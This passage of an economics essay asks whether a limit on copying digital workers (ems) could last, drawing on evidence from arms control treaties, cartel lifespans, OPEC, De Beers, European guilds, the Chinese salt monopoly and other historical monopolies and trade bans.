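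Governments have kept some other bans much longer. They have kept military bases out of Antarctica under a 1959 treaty and, as far as anyone knows, nuclear weapons out of orbit under a 1967 treaty. Neither ban has made the great powers give up much so far, so both are weak evidence about whether governments would keep limits on something valuable.

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The Republic reports that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps. Russia seems to have kept or nearly kept that promise, though an American compliance report quoted in FAS's *The Aftermath* concluded that it may have slightly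 exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

Both governments nearly complied with New START's limits without inspectors, which suggests that neither badly wanted more warheads in those years, or that satellite monitoring was enough to deter cheating. They still did not renew the treaty. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. After the treaty expired, Russia announced that it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

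The United States wants a broader treaty that covers China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refuses to join until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue" on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called this "useful but woefully insufficient", because the nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations on limits had begun by December.

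It is hard to know how much the expired treaties achieved. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, to about 12,000 warheads. Wolfsthal (*Why Arms Control?*, 2020) argues that verified agreements kept the arms race from getting worse. But the steepest cuts came as the Cold War ended, when both sides had less reason to keep the weapons, and they made some of those cuts without a treaty. The interwar naval limits reduced spending on large warships for over a decade, but governments kept building weapons the treaties did not cover.

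The ban on anti-personnel landmines shows the effect of changed interests most clearly. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 convention, and its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines to defend their borders. All five gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They followed the rules for withdrawal, and there is little sign that they had violated the ban beforehand. Ukraine, already at war, declared that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a member leave during a war.

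### What a permanent limit would require

Arms control has failed in three main ways. Sometimes governments never reach an agreement, as with limits on armies and air forces between the world wars or a treaty that includes China today. Sometimes they agree and a member cheats, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons and Syria with chemical ones. And sometimes members mostly comply until their interests change, then leave or let the treaty expire, as happened with treaties on battleships, landmines and long-range nuclear weapons.

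A permanent limit on growth or on copying ems would require countries to keep complying after it stopped suiting them, which none of these cases shows. The NPT comes closest, with 56 years in force and one withdrawal. It has lasted partly because great powers punish countries that try to leave and protect many that stay, and no great power has yet tested it by deciding that it wants more nuclear states.

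The lapse of a treaty limiting the copying of digital workers would also do more damage than the lapse of an arms control treaty. When the naval treaties ended, a new battleship still took years to build, so rivals had time to respond. If a copying treaty lapsed, the first country to resume copying could be far ahead within months. Restoring the limit would then mean persuading that country either to delete most of its digital workers or to stop copying while it had a huge lead.

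A limit that lasted the median 15 years would still be useful, because it would delay the em era by many times that era's expected length and give people time to prepare. But it would only postpone the low wages that Hanson forecasts.

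## How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to raise prices, cut output or divide up customers. Cartels often have no court to enforce their agreements, so we can use how long they last to test the assumption that self-interested actors will fail to coordinate, at least in markets.

The repeated games described earlier show that a cartel can hold together, but only evidence can settle how often one does. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a range of studies and found that the average cartel lasted about five years. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. Many economists had come to expect cartels to collapse quickly after George Stigler argued in 1964 that members would secretly undercut one another.

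The table shows averages from several samples, including one that the same two economists built later.

| Sample | Legal position | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1920–1939 | Mostly legal, but no court would enforce them | 8.3 years; 3.7 without those the Second World War cut short |
| American export cartels, 1918–1965 | Exempt from antitrust law | About 5.3 years (median) |
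| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | Legal, with active government support | 10 years |
| Cartels prosecuted in the United States, 1950–1969 | Illegal | 7.5 years |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 | Illegal | 8.1 years |

Case studies of 19 industries gave a higher average of 14 years but a median of only six. Historians and economists tend to pick industries with long or eventful cartel histories, such as diamonds, and a few very long-lived cases raise the average.

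These life spans compare well with those of new businesses. In one large survey, about 60% of new American firms closed within five years. But a cartel that lasted a long time may not have achieved much, because some continued on paper with little effect on prices.

Cartels also break down and form again, which makes it hard to say when one has ended. Aluminium producers formed six between 1901 and 1931, and none lasted more than five years. An observer could count these as six failures or as one 35-year effort with gaps. The gaps lost aluminium producers some profit, but a limit on copying ems would be hard to restore after even a short gap.

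### What ends a cartel

In the 19 case-study industries, new competitors were the most common cause of collapse, breaking up just over a third of the cartels. Disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter, wars 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Secret cheating ended fewer than one in ten. In other samples, cheating and disagreement together ended between a quarter and almost 60% of cartels, but those samples do not separate members that cheat in secret from members that openly demand a bigger share.

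Secret cheating does less damage than Stigler expected because successful cartels work to detect it or remove the gain from it. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", set the broad terms, and "the sherpas" below them exchanged monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less.

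Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. It identified the main cause of each break-up.

| Cause of break-up | Cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation prompted by whistleblowers and other sources | 29 | 8.2 |
| Investigation that grew out of another case | 13 | 8.8 |
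| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Authorities directly ended 49 of the 81 cartels (60%), while cheating ended 7%. Levenstein and Suslow write that almost 80% ended with antitrust intervention, but that figure is roughly right only if it includes the amnesty cases.

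Those 17 cases are hard to classify. Amnesty policies encourage betrayal by sparing the first member to confess some or all of the punishment, but firms choose when to confess. When the French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc was under investigation over vitamins, it gave evidence against a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, and kept quiet about another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer, Monsanto, refused to join. The methylglucamine cartel controlled its whole market and was still profitable.

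### How much competition depends on antitrust

If governments end most long-lived cartels, the competition that follows results partly from policy. A forecaster could not then cite today's competitive markets as evidence of what happens when nobody coordinates.

The 81 cartels lasted 654 years in total, and cheating and outside producers ended 13 of them, or one for every 50 cartel-years. If those had been the only dangers, and the risk had stayed constant, the average cartel would, by a rough calculation, have lasted about 50 years instead of eight. Counting the amnesty cases as voluntary break-ups lowers the average to about 22 years. Even with a 50-year average, only about one cartel in seven would last a century.

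These figures are too high because the sample includes only cartels that were convicted. A cartel that fell apart after six months and left no evidence would not be in it. A cartel founded in 1975 also had to survive until about 1990 to be included, so any from that year that lasted less than about 15 years are missing.

According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates suggest that authorities have uncovered 10–33% of cartels since the Second World War. If they directly ended 60% of the cartels they uncovered, as in the sample of 81, they ended 6–20% of all cartels. Antitrust authorities therefore probably do not end most cartels, although they end most of the international ones they catch.

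It is less clear whether the cartels that authorities catch last for more or less time than the rest. If every cartel had the same constant risk of collapse and the same constant risk of discovery, those caught would last as long on average as the others. Differences in these risks between cartels can bias the average for caught cartels. In a hypothetical example, half of all cartels are fragile and collapse at a rate of 50% a year, the other half collapse at 5% a year, and authorities discover both kinds at 10% a year. The average cartel lasts 4.2 years, but the average caught cartel lasts 5.7, because the fragile ones usually collapse before authorities discover them.

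Differences in secrecy have the opposite effect. Suppose all cartels collapse at 5% a year, but authorities discover half of them at 20% a year and the better-hidden half at 2%. Cartels then last 9.1 years on average, but those caught last only 6.7. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang modelled how cartels form, collapse and get caught. In their model, tougher enforcement first destroys the least stable cartels. Those that remain are more stable, so the average life of newly discovered cartels rises for a while even though the policy is working. Levenstein and Suslow found this pattern in their data, where cartels that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998. The model helps to interpret changes in the average, but it does not provide an average corrected for undiscovered cartels.

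Antitrust law also affects cartels it never catches. In seven of the 19 case-study industries, members sold through a joint sales agency, which stops any one of them from secretly cutting its price. None of the 81 modern cartels used one, presumably because an agency would be too easy to spot. American trade associations, which once helped many cartels to organise, do not appear in the modern sample either. Nobody can count the cartels that firms decided not to form for fear of prison.

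Levenstein and Suslow also estimate that the risk of break-up rose about fourfold after 1995, when enforcement became much tougher, even for cartels that authorities did not break up. Part of that rise appears because the sample leaves out earlier break-ups, and part may come from other changes, such as the growth of Chinese vitamin producers.

However, the averages in the first table show that legal cartels did not generally outlive illegal ones, except for the Japanese ones, which had their government's help. Disputes, new competitors and wars were enough to end most legal cartels within a few years. Antitrust policy probably keeps many markets more competitive than they would otherwise be, but competition would return to many of them even without it.

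### OPEC

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) resembles a treaty on ems more closely, because its members are governments. No antitrust authority has managed to break it up, and no court can make a member keep its promises. Levenstein and Suslow left OPEC out of their review because state-run cartels pursue political aims as well as profit and enforce their agreements differently.

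The political scientist Jeff Colgan examined OPEC's record in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He found that members had produced more than their quotas allowed about 96% of the time since quotas began in 1982. Countries also did not cut output when they joined. He concluded that OPEC had not worked as a cartel for most of its history and was closer to a political club whose members gained prestige from the belief that it controlled the oil price.

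How much output a cartel member holds back depends on how much it could produce, as well as on how closely it keeps to its quota. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties. Suppose a country could pump 10 million barrels of oil a day, accepts a quota of 7 million and pumps 7.7 million. It has exceeded its quota by 10% but still holds back 2.3 million barrels a day. If it could pump only 7.7 million, it would be holding back nothing.

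Gulf producers leave cheap oil in the ground while companies elsewhere drill much more expensive wells. This is better evidence of OPEC's influence, because in a fully competitive market the cheapest oil would generally be produced first. But much of the spare capacity belongs to Saudi Arabia, which is large enough to raise the price by itself.

Saudi Arabia has also tried to discipline other producers. In the early 1980s it cut its own output by more than half to support the price while other members exceeded their quotas. In late 1985 it gave up and raised production, and by mid-1986 the price had fallen by more than half. It started another price war in March 2020, after Russia refused to join new cuts. A month later, as demand collapsed in the pandemic, OPEC, Russia and several other producers agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest cut ever. Producers can limit output when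 they share a strong interest in doing so, at least for a while.

High prices brought in competitors, first from the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico and later from American shale. Qatar left OPEC in 2019, Ecuador in 2020, and Angola in January 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

Eight countries in the wider group that includes Russia raised their production limits through most of 2025, partly because they were frustrated with members that kept exceeding them. They then agreed to hold output steady for the first three months of 2026. Iraq, Kazakhstan and others had filed schedules of extra cuts to make up for past overproduction. These schedules resemble the citric acid cartel's rule, but nobody could force a government to carry them out.

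### De Beers

De Beers, a South African company, controlled most of the world's supply of rough diamonds for about a century. Cecil Rhodes and his partners gave it its lasting form in 1888 by merging the mines around Kimberley, so at first it was closer to a monopoly than a cartel. As others found diamonds elsewhere, De Beers signed agreements to buy their output and sold it through a single organisation in London. Levenstein and Suslow count 100 years before the arrangement first broke down. The leading firm's market share fell only from nearly 100% in 1880 to 80% in 1994.

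The single sales organisation made secret price-cutting difficult, because members did not set their own prices. De Beers also held a large stock of diamonds. It added to the stock when demand was weak, which kept prices up, and could sell from it to punish a supplier that left. After Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) began selling its own diamonds in 1981, the price of its low-grade stones fell sharply as De Beers put similar stones on the market. Zaire returned in 1983. De Beers usually brought new producers into the system instead of fighting them.

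Supporting the diamond price became too expensive for De Beers in the 1990s. Russian stones reached the market outside the agreed channel after the Soviet Union collapsed. The owners of the huge Argyle mine in Australia stopped selling through De Beers in 1996, and Canada opened its first diamond mine in 1998. De Beers had to hold back more and more of its own diamonds to maintain a price that also benefited its competitors. In 2000 it announced that it would stop trying to control world supply, and its market share later fell below 40%.

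Antitrust authorities played a smaller part. An American case against De Beers in the 1940s failed because the court had no jurisdiction over the company. In 2004 De Beers pleaded guilty to fixing the price of industrial diamonds. In 2006 it promised the European Commission that it would phase out its purchases from Russia's main producer, but by then it had already given up its central policy.

De Beers shows that private control of supply can last for generations without a world authority behind it. But De Beers had advantages that a treaty on ems would lack. Few places have diamonds worth mining, and governments often control access to them. Mines also can't be copied the way ems can, so a new competitor needs a new deposit and years of construction.

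### What helps a cartel survive

Theorists expect cartels to last longer when they have few members, when their market is hard to enter, and when members can monitor and punish one another. The evidence supports only some of these predictions.

Governments and em clans are both far more numerous than the members of a typical modern cartel, which has about seven. But the number of members had no measurable effect on break-ups in the sample of 81 cartels. In an older American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten firms lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Large cartels often relied on a trade association to collect information and settle disputes. In the sample of 81, an active association cut the risk of collapse from within by nearly 80%, but it also left evidence that made prosecution more likely. A large membership may therefore not rule out a treaty on ems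 if the treaty has a capable secretariat, and governments that signed one would not risk prosecution.

**Barriers to entry.** American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, with help from some state governments, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because anyone could start making salt. Shipping cartels lasted for decades, and their members sometimes cut fares by half or more on the routes a newcomer had chosen. Em cartels look more like the salt cartels, since a rival clan could train one member in any well-paid skill and then copy that member. For ems, control over chip supplies might be the closest equivalent to control over diamond mines.

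About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged sales data or had other ways of checking on members. Monitoring had no measurable effect on survival, probably because too few cartels went without it to allow a comparison. A firm can also ask its customers what a rival charges, but a government hiding ems in a data centre may have no outside customers for other governments to ask.

**Punishment and compensation.** Almost every cartel could threaten members that cheated, but only 19% carried out a punishment, and the cartels that did were about four times as likely to collapse from within. Punishment may not have caused the collapse, because cartels usually punish when members already disagree about the terms. Cartels that settled in advance how a firm over its quota would compensate the others had about an 86% lower risk of collapsing from within, though this may partly reflect trust that already existed.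 A treaty on ems could include a similar rule, requiring a country that ran too many ems to hire ems from countries that ran too few.

Cartels were about 3.4 times as likely to break up when a member earned too little to cover the interest on its debts. Such a firm cares more about cash now than about profits in ten years, and it may fail before the other members can punish it for cheating. Market interest rates made no difference in that sample. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013 and found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high.

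Impatience would make it hard for ems to limit their own copying. Like a nearly bankrupt firm, a clan living near subsistence, perhaps in debt for its hardware, could hardly afford to turn down work today to keep wages high next year. Ems could keep a limit more easily if they agreed on it while wages were still high, but each new copy would also earn the most then.

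## Guilds, state monopolies and closed countries

Private cartels usually break up within a decade, but producers backed by a government have kept competitors out for centuries. European craftsmen did this through guilds, and Chinese governments did it by taking over the sale of salt. These cases are the strongest historical evidence against treating open competition as normal.

### How guilds kept competitors out

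A guild was an association of people in one occupation who held the exclusive right to practise it in a town or district. Its full members, called masters, mostly owned small workshops and employed others, so a guild was closer to a cartel than to a trade union. For her book *The European Guilds* (2019), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie collected 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies, from the late tenth century to the nineteenth.

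New masters had to pay an entry fee, which Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, puts at an average of 276 days of a labourer's wages across a sample of 1,102 guilds. Masters' sons paid less than half of what other local applicants did. Fewer than 1% of guilds let women become masters, and nearly all of them excluded Jews. In 47 towns for which she has figures, guild masters headed only 36% of households.

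Guilds also limited how much each master could make, usually through quotas or rules on working hours, equipment and the number of employees. Ogilvie estimates that a successful guild could hold output to between a third and two thirds of what its members could have produced. Where she could compare guild prices with others, guild prices were 47% higher on average. Masters also agreed not to compete for workers. One German guild forbade members to offer workers a hot drink in the evening, because other masters would have had to do the same.

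Unlike a modern cartel, a guild could take people who broke its rules to court. Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* describes a Bohemian court that fined three villagers in 1662 for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. In 1742 a German town court jailed a villager's wife for selling nails from elsewhere. Rulers helped because guilds gave them cash, cheap loans and help collecting taxes. The average guild in a sample of 43 spent the equivalent of 1,759 days of a master's wages on lobbying every year.

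People still broke guild rules, but Ogilvie argues in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* that guilds enforced them well enough to matter, since few outsiders would otherwise have spent so much to join a guild or get around its rules. In 1706, for example, unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were paying guild officials bribes worth one or two years' wages for a journeyman (a trained worker who was not yet a master).

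These figures are less exact than they look. Jan de Vries (2019), reviewing *The European Guilds*, points out that the database mixes recorded events with written rules and the claims of interested parties, and he doubts that it can settle how guilds behaved. Guilds also covered only a small part of the economy, because most were urban and around nine in ten Europeans lived in the countryside. Landlords and villages restricted competition there in other ways.

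### The dispute between Ogilvie and Epstein

S. R. Epstein, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, thought that guilds did more good than harm. In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), he argued that guilds arose to teach skills that workers could use anywhere. A master who trains a boy in such a skill risks losing him to a rival as soon as the boy becomes useful. If a guild makes apprentices serve their full terms, masters have more reason to teach them.

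Epstein added that travelling journeymen spread techniques between towns, and that monopoly profits gave inventors a temporary reward. The guilds' main competitor was "putting out", in which merchants supplied materials to villagers who worked at home. Epstein thought this system used more new techniques than it created. Epstein (2006) also rejected the idea that guilds had kept technical progress close to zero before 1800.

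Ogilvie disputes most of this. She finds that between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out, and that 60% of Italian guilds required no training at all. Fewer than one in ten new masters in the ribbon-makers' guild at Rouen had apprenticed in the guild, and most of the rest were masters' sons or had bought their way in. She also argues that a guild monopoly was a poor reward for invention, because it was permanent and every master shared in it whether or not he invented anything.

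Guilds often used quality rules to keep prices up. In 1661 a German weavers' guild refused to certify the cloth of one member, Jacob Zeyher, complaining that it was terrible and that he sold it very cheaply. Zeyher answered that his customers wanted it that way.

The dispute peaked in an exchange in the *Economic History Review*. Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, accused Ogilvie of treating one German district, Württemberg, as typical of Europe and of underestimating guilds in England and the Low Countries, two of the most successful economies of the time. Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that she had compared Württemberg with industries elsewhere and found no link between guilds and good quality. She also denied that guilds must have been useful because they lasted so long, since an institution can shrink the economy and still survive for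 centuries if it gives powerful people a large enough share. Epstein had died in 2007 and could not answer her.

Ogilvie has much broader evidence than Epstein on how guilds treated outsiders. Her claim that strong guilds slowed economic growth is less well supported. Countries with weak guilds did grow faster, but de Vries objects that north-western Europe differed from the rest of the continent in too many other ways for this to be much evidence that guilds made the difference.

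Epstein and Ogilvie both accept that guilds restricted entry for centuries, and either account would weaken the case for assuming competition. If Epstein is right, a country that limits competition may gain skills and inventions, so it need not fall behind its rivals in the way Bostrom fears. If Ogilvie is right, a harmful restriction can last for hundreds of years simply because it benefits the people who enforce it.

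### What ended the guilds

Guilds began to weaken in the Low Countries and England after about 1500, when merchants moved work to the countryside. According to Ogilvie, no city could police the villages properly, because other cities' merchants wanted to do business there too. The rural district of Hondschoote in Flanders became a textile centre with tens of thousands of producers and traders outside any guild. In England, Henry VIII dissolved guilds in the 1530s and 1540s, partly to seize their property. Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600.

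Political borders also helped people escape guild restrictions. When guilds in the Rhineland opposed English textile machinery, local businessmen got factory permits from neighbouring states.

In most of Europe, though, rural competition did not end the guilds. City guilds in France, Spain and many German territories persuaded their rulers to protect them from village competition, and in some regions rural craftsmen formed guilds of their own. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small enclaves where guilds had no power, yet the guilds outside the enclaves kept their privileges.

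Governments ended those guilds by law. The French minister Turgot abolished most of them in 1776, but the king dismissed him within months and restored them. The revolutionary government abolished them for good in 1791, and tens of thousands of people then applied to work in trades that had been closed to them. French armies brought abolition to the Low Countries, the Rhineland and parts of Italy. Prussia ended compulsory membership in 1810–11, after Napoleon defeated it. Württemberg and Baden waited until 1862 and Bavaria until 1868, and the North German Confederation adopted a single law on freedom of trade for all its member states in 1869. Ogilvie dates the last abolition in Europe to 1883, nearly 900 years after the first guilds in her database.

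Epstein concluded that guilds disappeared because states abolished them, not because they had failed to adapt. This explanation fits France and the German states better than England. Ogilvie adds that some rulers lost interest in protecting guilds once they could raise money through general taxes and public borrowing. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that no longer needs the guilds' money can more easily abolish them.

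### The Chinese salt monopoly

Salt suited a government monopoly because everyone needed it and only certain places could produce it. The Han dynasty took control of salt in about 117 BC. Later governments gave up the monopoly for long periods, but the Tang dynasty restored it in 758, and by the late eighth century it supplied about half of the central government's revenue. Some form of it survived every later change of dynasty and the communist revolution. In 2017 the government let salt producers set their own prices and sell outside their home regions, though it still licenses them.

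Smugglers always handled a large part of the salt trade. Huang Chao, whose rebels took the Tang capital in 881, had been a salt smuggler. Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), officials divided the country into about a dozen zones and required people in each to buy salt from particular works. People near a boundary could often get cheaper salt from the next zone. Historians' estimates of the smuggled share vary, but for some regions they reach about half of the salt people ate.

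Even with this much smuggling, a monopoly can raise the price. Suppose a sack of salt costs 1 to produce and the government charges 10. A smuggler pays 1 for the salt, and bribes and the risk of punishment cost him another 5, so he cannot charge less than 6. He can undercut the government, but his customers still pay at least six times the cost of production.

A limit on copying ems could work the same way. If an illegal em cost 1 in hardware and power and 5 in expected penalties, nobody could profitably hire it out for less than 6. Lawful ems could then earn up to about six times subsistence even if illegal copying were common. This depends on keeping the expected penalty high as the number of evaders grows, and smuggled ems, unlike smuggled salt, can multiply. The limit would also fail if employers could legally buy em labor from a country with no penalty.

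### The East India Company

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company the sole right, among her subjects, to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan. English merchants who ignored the monopoly, known as interlopers, became so influential that Parliament chartered a rival company in 1698, and the two companies merged about ten years later. Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813 and the China trade in 1833, so the monopoly lasted 213 years for India and 233 for China.

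The East India Company could not keep foreigners out of the Asian trade. The Dutch founded their own company in 1602, and the French, Danes and Swedes also competed for Asian goods. British merchants who could not trade with Asia legally sometimes invested in these foreign companies or worked for them. The East India Company's monopoly survived largely because British law also controlled which Asian goods could enter Britain.

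Smugglers often evaded those controls, as they did in the British tea trade. By the early 1780s, British taxes on tea exceeded its price at the Company's auctions. Smugglers brought in tea that other European companies had bought in China, and contemporaries thought they supplied half or more of what Britain drank. In 1784 Parliament cut the tax to 12.5%, and the Company's sales more than doubled within two years. Some of the increase came from people drinking more tea because it was cheaper, but much of it probably came from buyers switching from smuggled tea.

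After independence, American merchants could trade with India and China while most British merchants could not, and British merchants cited this in arguing against the monopoly. Manufacturers and traders in ports outside London also campaigned against it, and Napoleon's blockade had made them keener to find new markets. Foreign competition therefore contributed to the end of the monopoly, but so did British businesses that wanted a share of the trade.

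### Japan's guns and ports

Firearms reached Japan in 1543, and within a few decades its warlords were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family won control in 1600 and ruled as shoguns (military rulers) from 1603 to 1868. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan largely abandoned firearms under their rule. In his account, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one town, required its permission for every order and bought few guns itself. He added that warriors preferred swords, which marked their social rank, and that the country was hard to invade. Writing in an age of nuclear weapons, he offered this as proof that people can turn back from a military technology.

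Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), described guns as common in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. The authorities registered and licensed these guns instead of eliminating them, and regional lords kept guns in their armouries. On this view, the Japanese stopped improving firearms mainly because they had stopped fighting wars.

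The critics probably have the better case. Perrin's account would be evidence that a society can choose to give up a useful weapon. In the critics' account, about 260 regional lords stopped competing in arms once one of them could overrule the rest, which is less surprising. Before then, none of the main rivals had given up guns.

In the 1630s the shoguns also forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The Dutch were then the only Europeans who could trade with Japan, and officials soon confined them to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. The phrase "closed country" exaggerates this policy, as the historian Ronald Toby has argued. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki, and Japan kept up trade and diplomacy with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. The shoguns mainly wanted to control foreign trade, and when they tightened the limits on it in the 1680s, smuggling became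 a nuisance.

The restrictions lasted about 215 years. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate signed a treaty eight months later. Regular trade with the West followed in 1859. Control of weapons soon broke down too. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Choshu, bought thousands of modern rifles through foreign merchants and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868.

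### The Ming ban on sea trade

The first Ming emperor forbade private overseas trade in 1371. Trade was legal only during official visits by foreign envoys. The ban remained law for 196 years, but officials enforced it unevenly, especially in Fujian, a mountainous coastal province where many people made their living from the sea.

By the 1540s merchants could make large profits by taking Chinese silk to Japan and bringing back silver. In 1548 the official Zhu Wan destroyed a major smuggling port on an island near Ningbo. He also accused leading local families of taking part in the trade. Their allies at court had him dismissed, and he killed himself. Other smugglers worked from bases in Japan, where Chinese officials could not reach them, and smuggling turned into large-scale raids on the coast in the 1550s. In 1567 the government began to license private voyages from one port in Fujian,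 though it still forbade trade with Japan.

The Qing dynasty later tried a harsher ban. In 1661 it ordered people along the south-eastern coast to move inland so that they could not supply a rival regime on Taiwan. It reopened the coast to trade in 1684 because it had conquered Taiwan the year before, not because the regime there had broken the ban.

### How far the authority reached

The cases suggest that a government can suppress competition for a long time if its authority covers everyone who might compete. We test this in the table.

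| Restriction | In force | Competitors beyond its reach | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilds in France | Twelfth century to 1791 | Rural producers and exempt enclaves, in part | The revolutionary government |
| Guilds in most German states | Twelfth century to the 1860s | Producers in neighbouring states | Governments, in some places after French conquest |
| Chinese salt monopoly | 758–2017, in various forms | Very few, though smugglers operated inside China | The government |
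| East India Company monopoly | 1600–1813 (India) and 1833 (China) | Other European companies, later American merchants | Parliament, under pressure from excluded merchants |
| Japanese limits on Western trade | 1639–1854 | Western states | The American navy |
| Ming ban on private sea trade | 1371–1567 | Smugglers based overseas | The government, after years of smuggling and raids |

The salt monopoly fits this pattern best. It lasted longest, and one government controlled both the places where salt was made and the people who ate it. Japan also fits, since its rules held until a stronger outsider arrived. The pattern explains less about France, where a domestic change of government ended the guilds. Outsiders clearly ended one of the six restrictions and helped to end two others. This count is only a rough guide, since there are so few cases and all of them are well known because they lasted.

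A worldwide authority would therefore face no threat from outsiders, but its own rulers could still repeal a limit on copying ems, as earlier rulers did with the rules on salt and the French guilds. A permanent limit would require a world authority that never repealed it.

Guilds are the clearest exception to the pattern. They restricted trades across hundreds of towns and states for centuries, even though no common authority required it. High transport costs protected them, and governments shut out some competing goods. For example, most European states blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on a new loom that could weave several at once.

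Slow growth probably protected guilds too. Suppose regions without guilds began with a tenth of Europe's output and grew 0.2% a year faster than the rest. By the takeover formula used earlier, they would need about 1,100 years to reach half. Centuries can therefore pass with little economic change. At Hanson's growth rate for farming populations, guilds lasted for roughly one doubling. A limit on ems would have to survive 12 to 24 doublings to last through the em era.

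The salt monopoly is some evidence that a rule can survive faster change. China's economy grew more than thirtyfold between 1978 and 2017, or about five doublings, and the monopoly lasted throughout. But by then salt was cheap and unimportant, so few people had much to gain by breaking it.

### What a forecaster can infer

Someone who expects regulation can use these cases against Hanson's claim that actual regulation is usually light. Ogilvie finds that before the Industrial Revolution, associations that restricted entry were the norm in all but the poorest occupations. Light regulation may describe many modern markets, but it poorly describes how European towns worked for most of the past thousand years. Hanson can still defend his baseline as the simplest case to analyse, because that defence does not depend on history.

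The cases also suggest who might support a limit on copying. Ems who already had good jobs would gain from it, as guild masters gained from restricting entry, and a government could tax their higher wages in return for enforcing it. The losers would be employers, customers and the copies that nobody was allowed to make. Ogilvie thinks guilds lasted partly because the gains went to a small, organised group while the losses were spread widely, and a limit on copying could last for the same reason.

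Hanson's side can answer that none of these authorities covered the world. Even the Qing empire, with roughly a third of humanity in the early nineteenth century, had neighbours it could not control. If one country outside a limit on copying allowed it, em wages would still fall elsewhere once that country's ems' work, or the power that came from it, reached the other countries.

A country that wanted to protect its own ems would thus have to keep out cheap foreign work, as European states kept out ribbons. Em work would be harder to keep out, because much of it could cross the border as data. The country would also have to defend itself against a neighbour whose economy was doubling every month. The shoguns faced much slower growth abroad, but after two centuries of restricted trade they had fallen so far behind in naval power that they could not turn away a few American ships.

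## Similar regulation across countries without a treaty

Governments often restrict a technology in much the same way without signing a treaty about it, as the guilds of different European towns did. If governments did this with ems, copying might stay limited even though no government could enforce the limit on the others.

### Hanson's puzzle

Hanson raised this problem himself in 2020, four years after his book on ems. His blog post *The World Forager Elite* discusses a book that blames changing American attitudes and regulation for killing nuclear power and holding back aircraft. He asked how one country's rules could stop a technology everywhere when there are many dozens of countries. If countries compete, one country's refusal to use a technology should make the others more eager to adopt it, because they could gain an advantage over that country.

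Hanson could partly explain why countries regulate nuclear power similarly. Reactor technology is close to weapons technology, so major powers may have put pressure on other countries, and few countries can afford to develop reactors their own way. His other examples puzzled him more. Most of the world copied American aviation rules that he considers bad. On radio, he cites the economist Thomas Hazlett, who says the United States at first treated frequencies much like property, until Herbert Hoover broke that system so that the government could take control. Nearly every other country then copied the American approach and kept it for decades. Many people had also speculated that China would defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not.

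Hanson's last example was the pandemic. In February 2020, public health authorities were still talking about treating the new coronavirus like earlier ones. Then, in his account, elites around the world talked to one another and agreed on measures such as lockdowns and masks, and most authorities gave way. He complained that governments everywhere refused even small experiments with alternatives, such as deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines.

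These examples are somewhat more credible because they count against Hanson's own assumption of light regulation. But he dislikes most of the rules, including those that block the prediction markets he has long promoted, so he may overstate how uniform the rules are.

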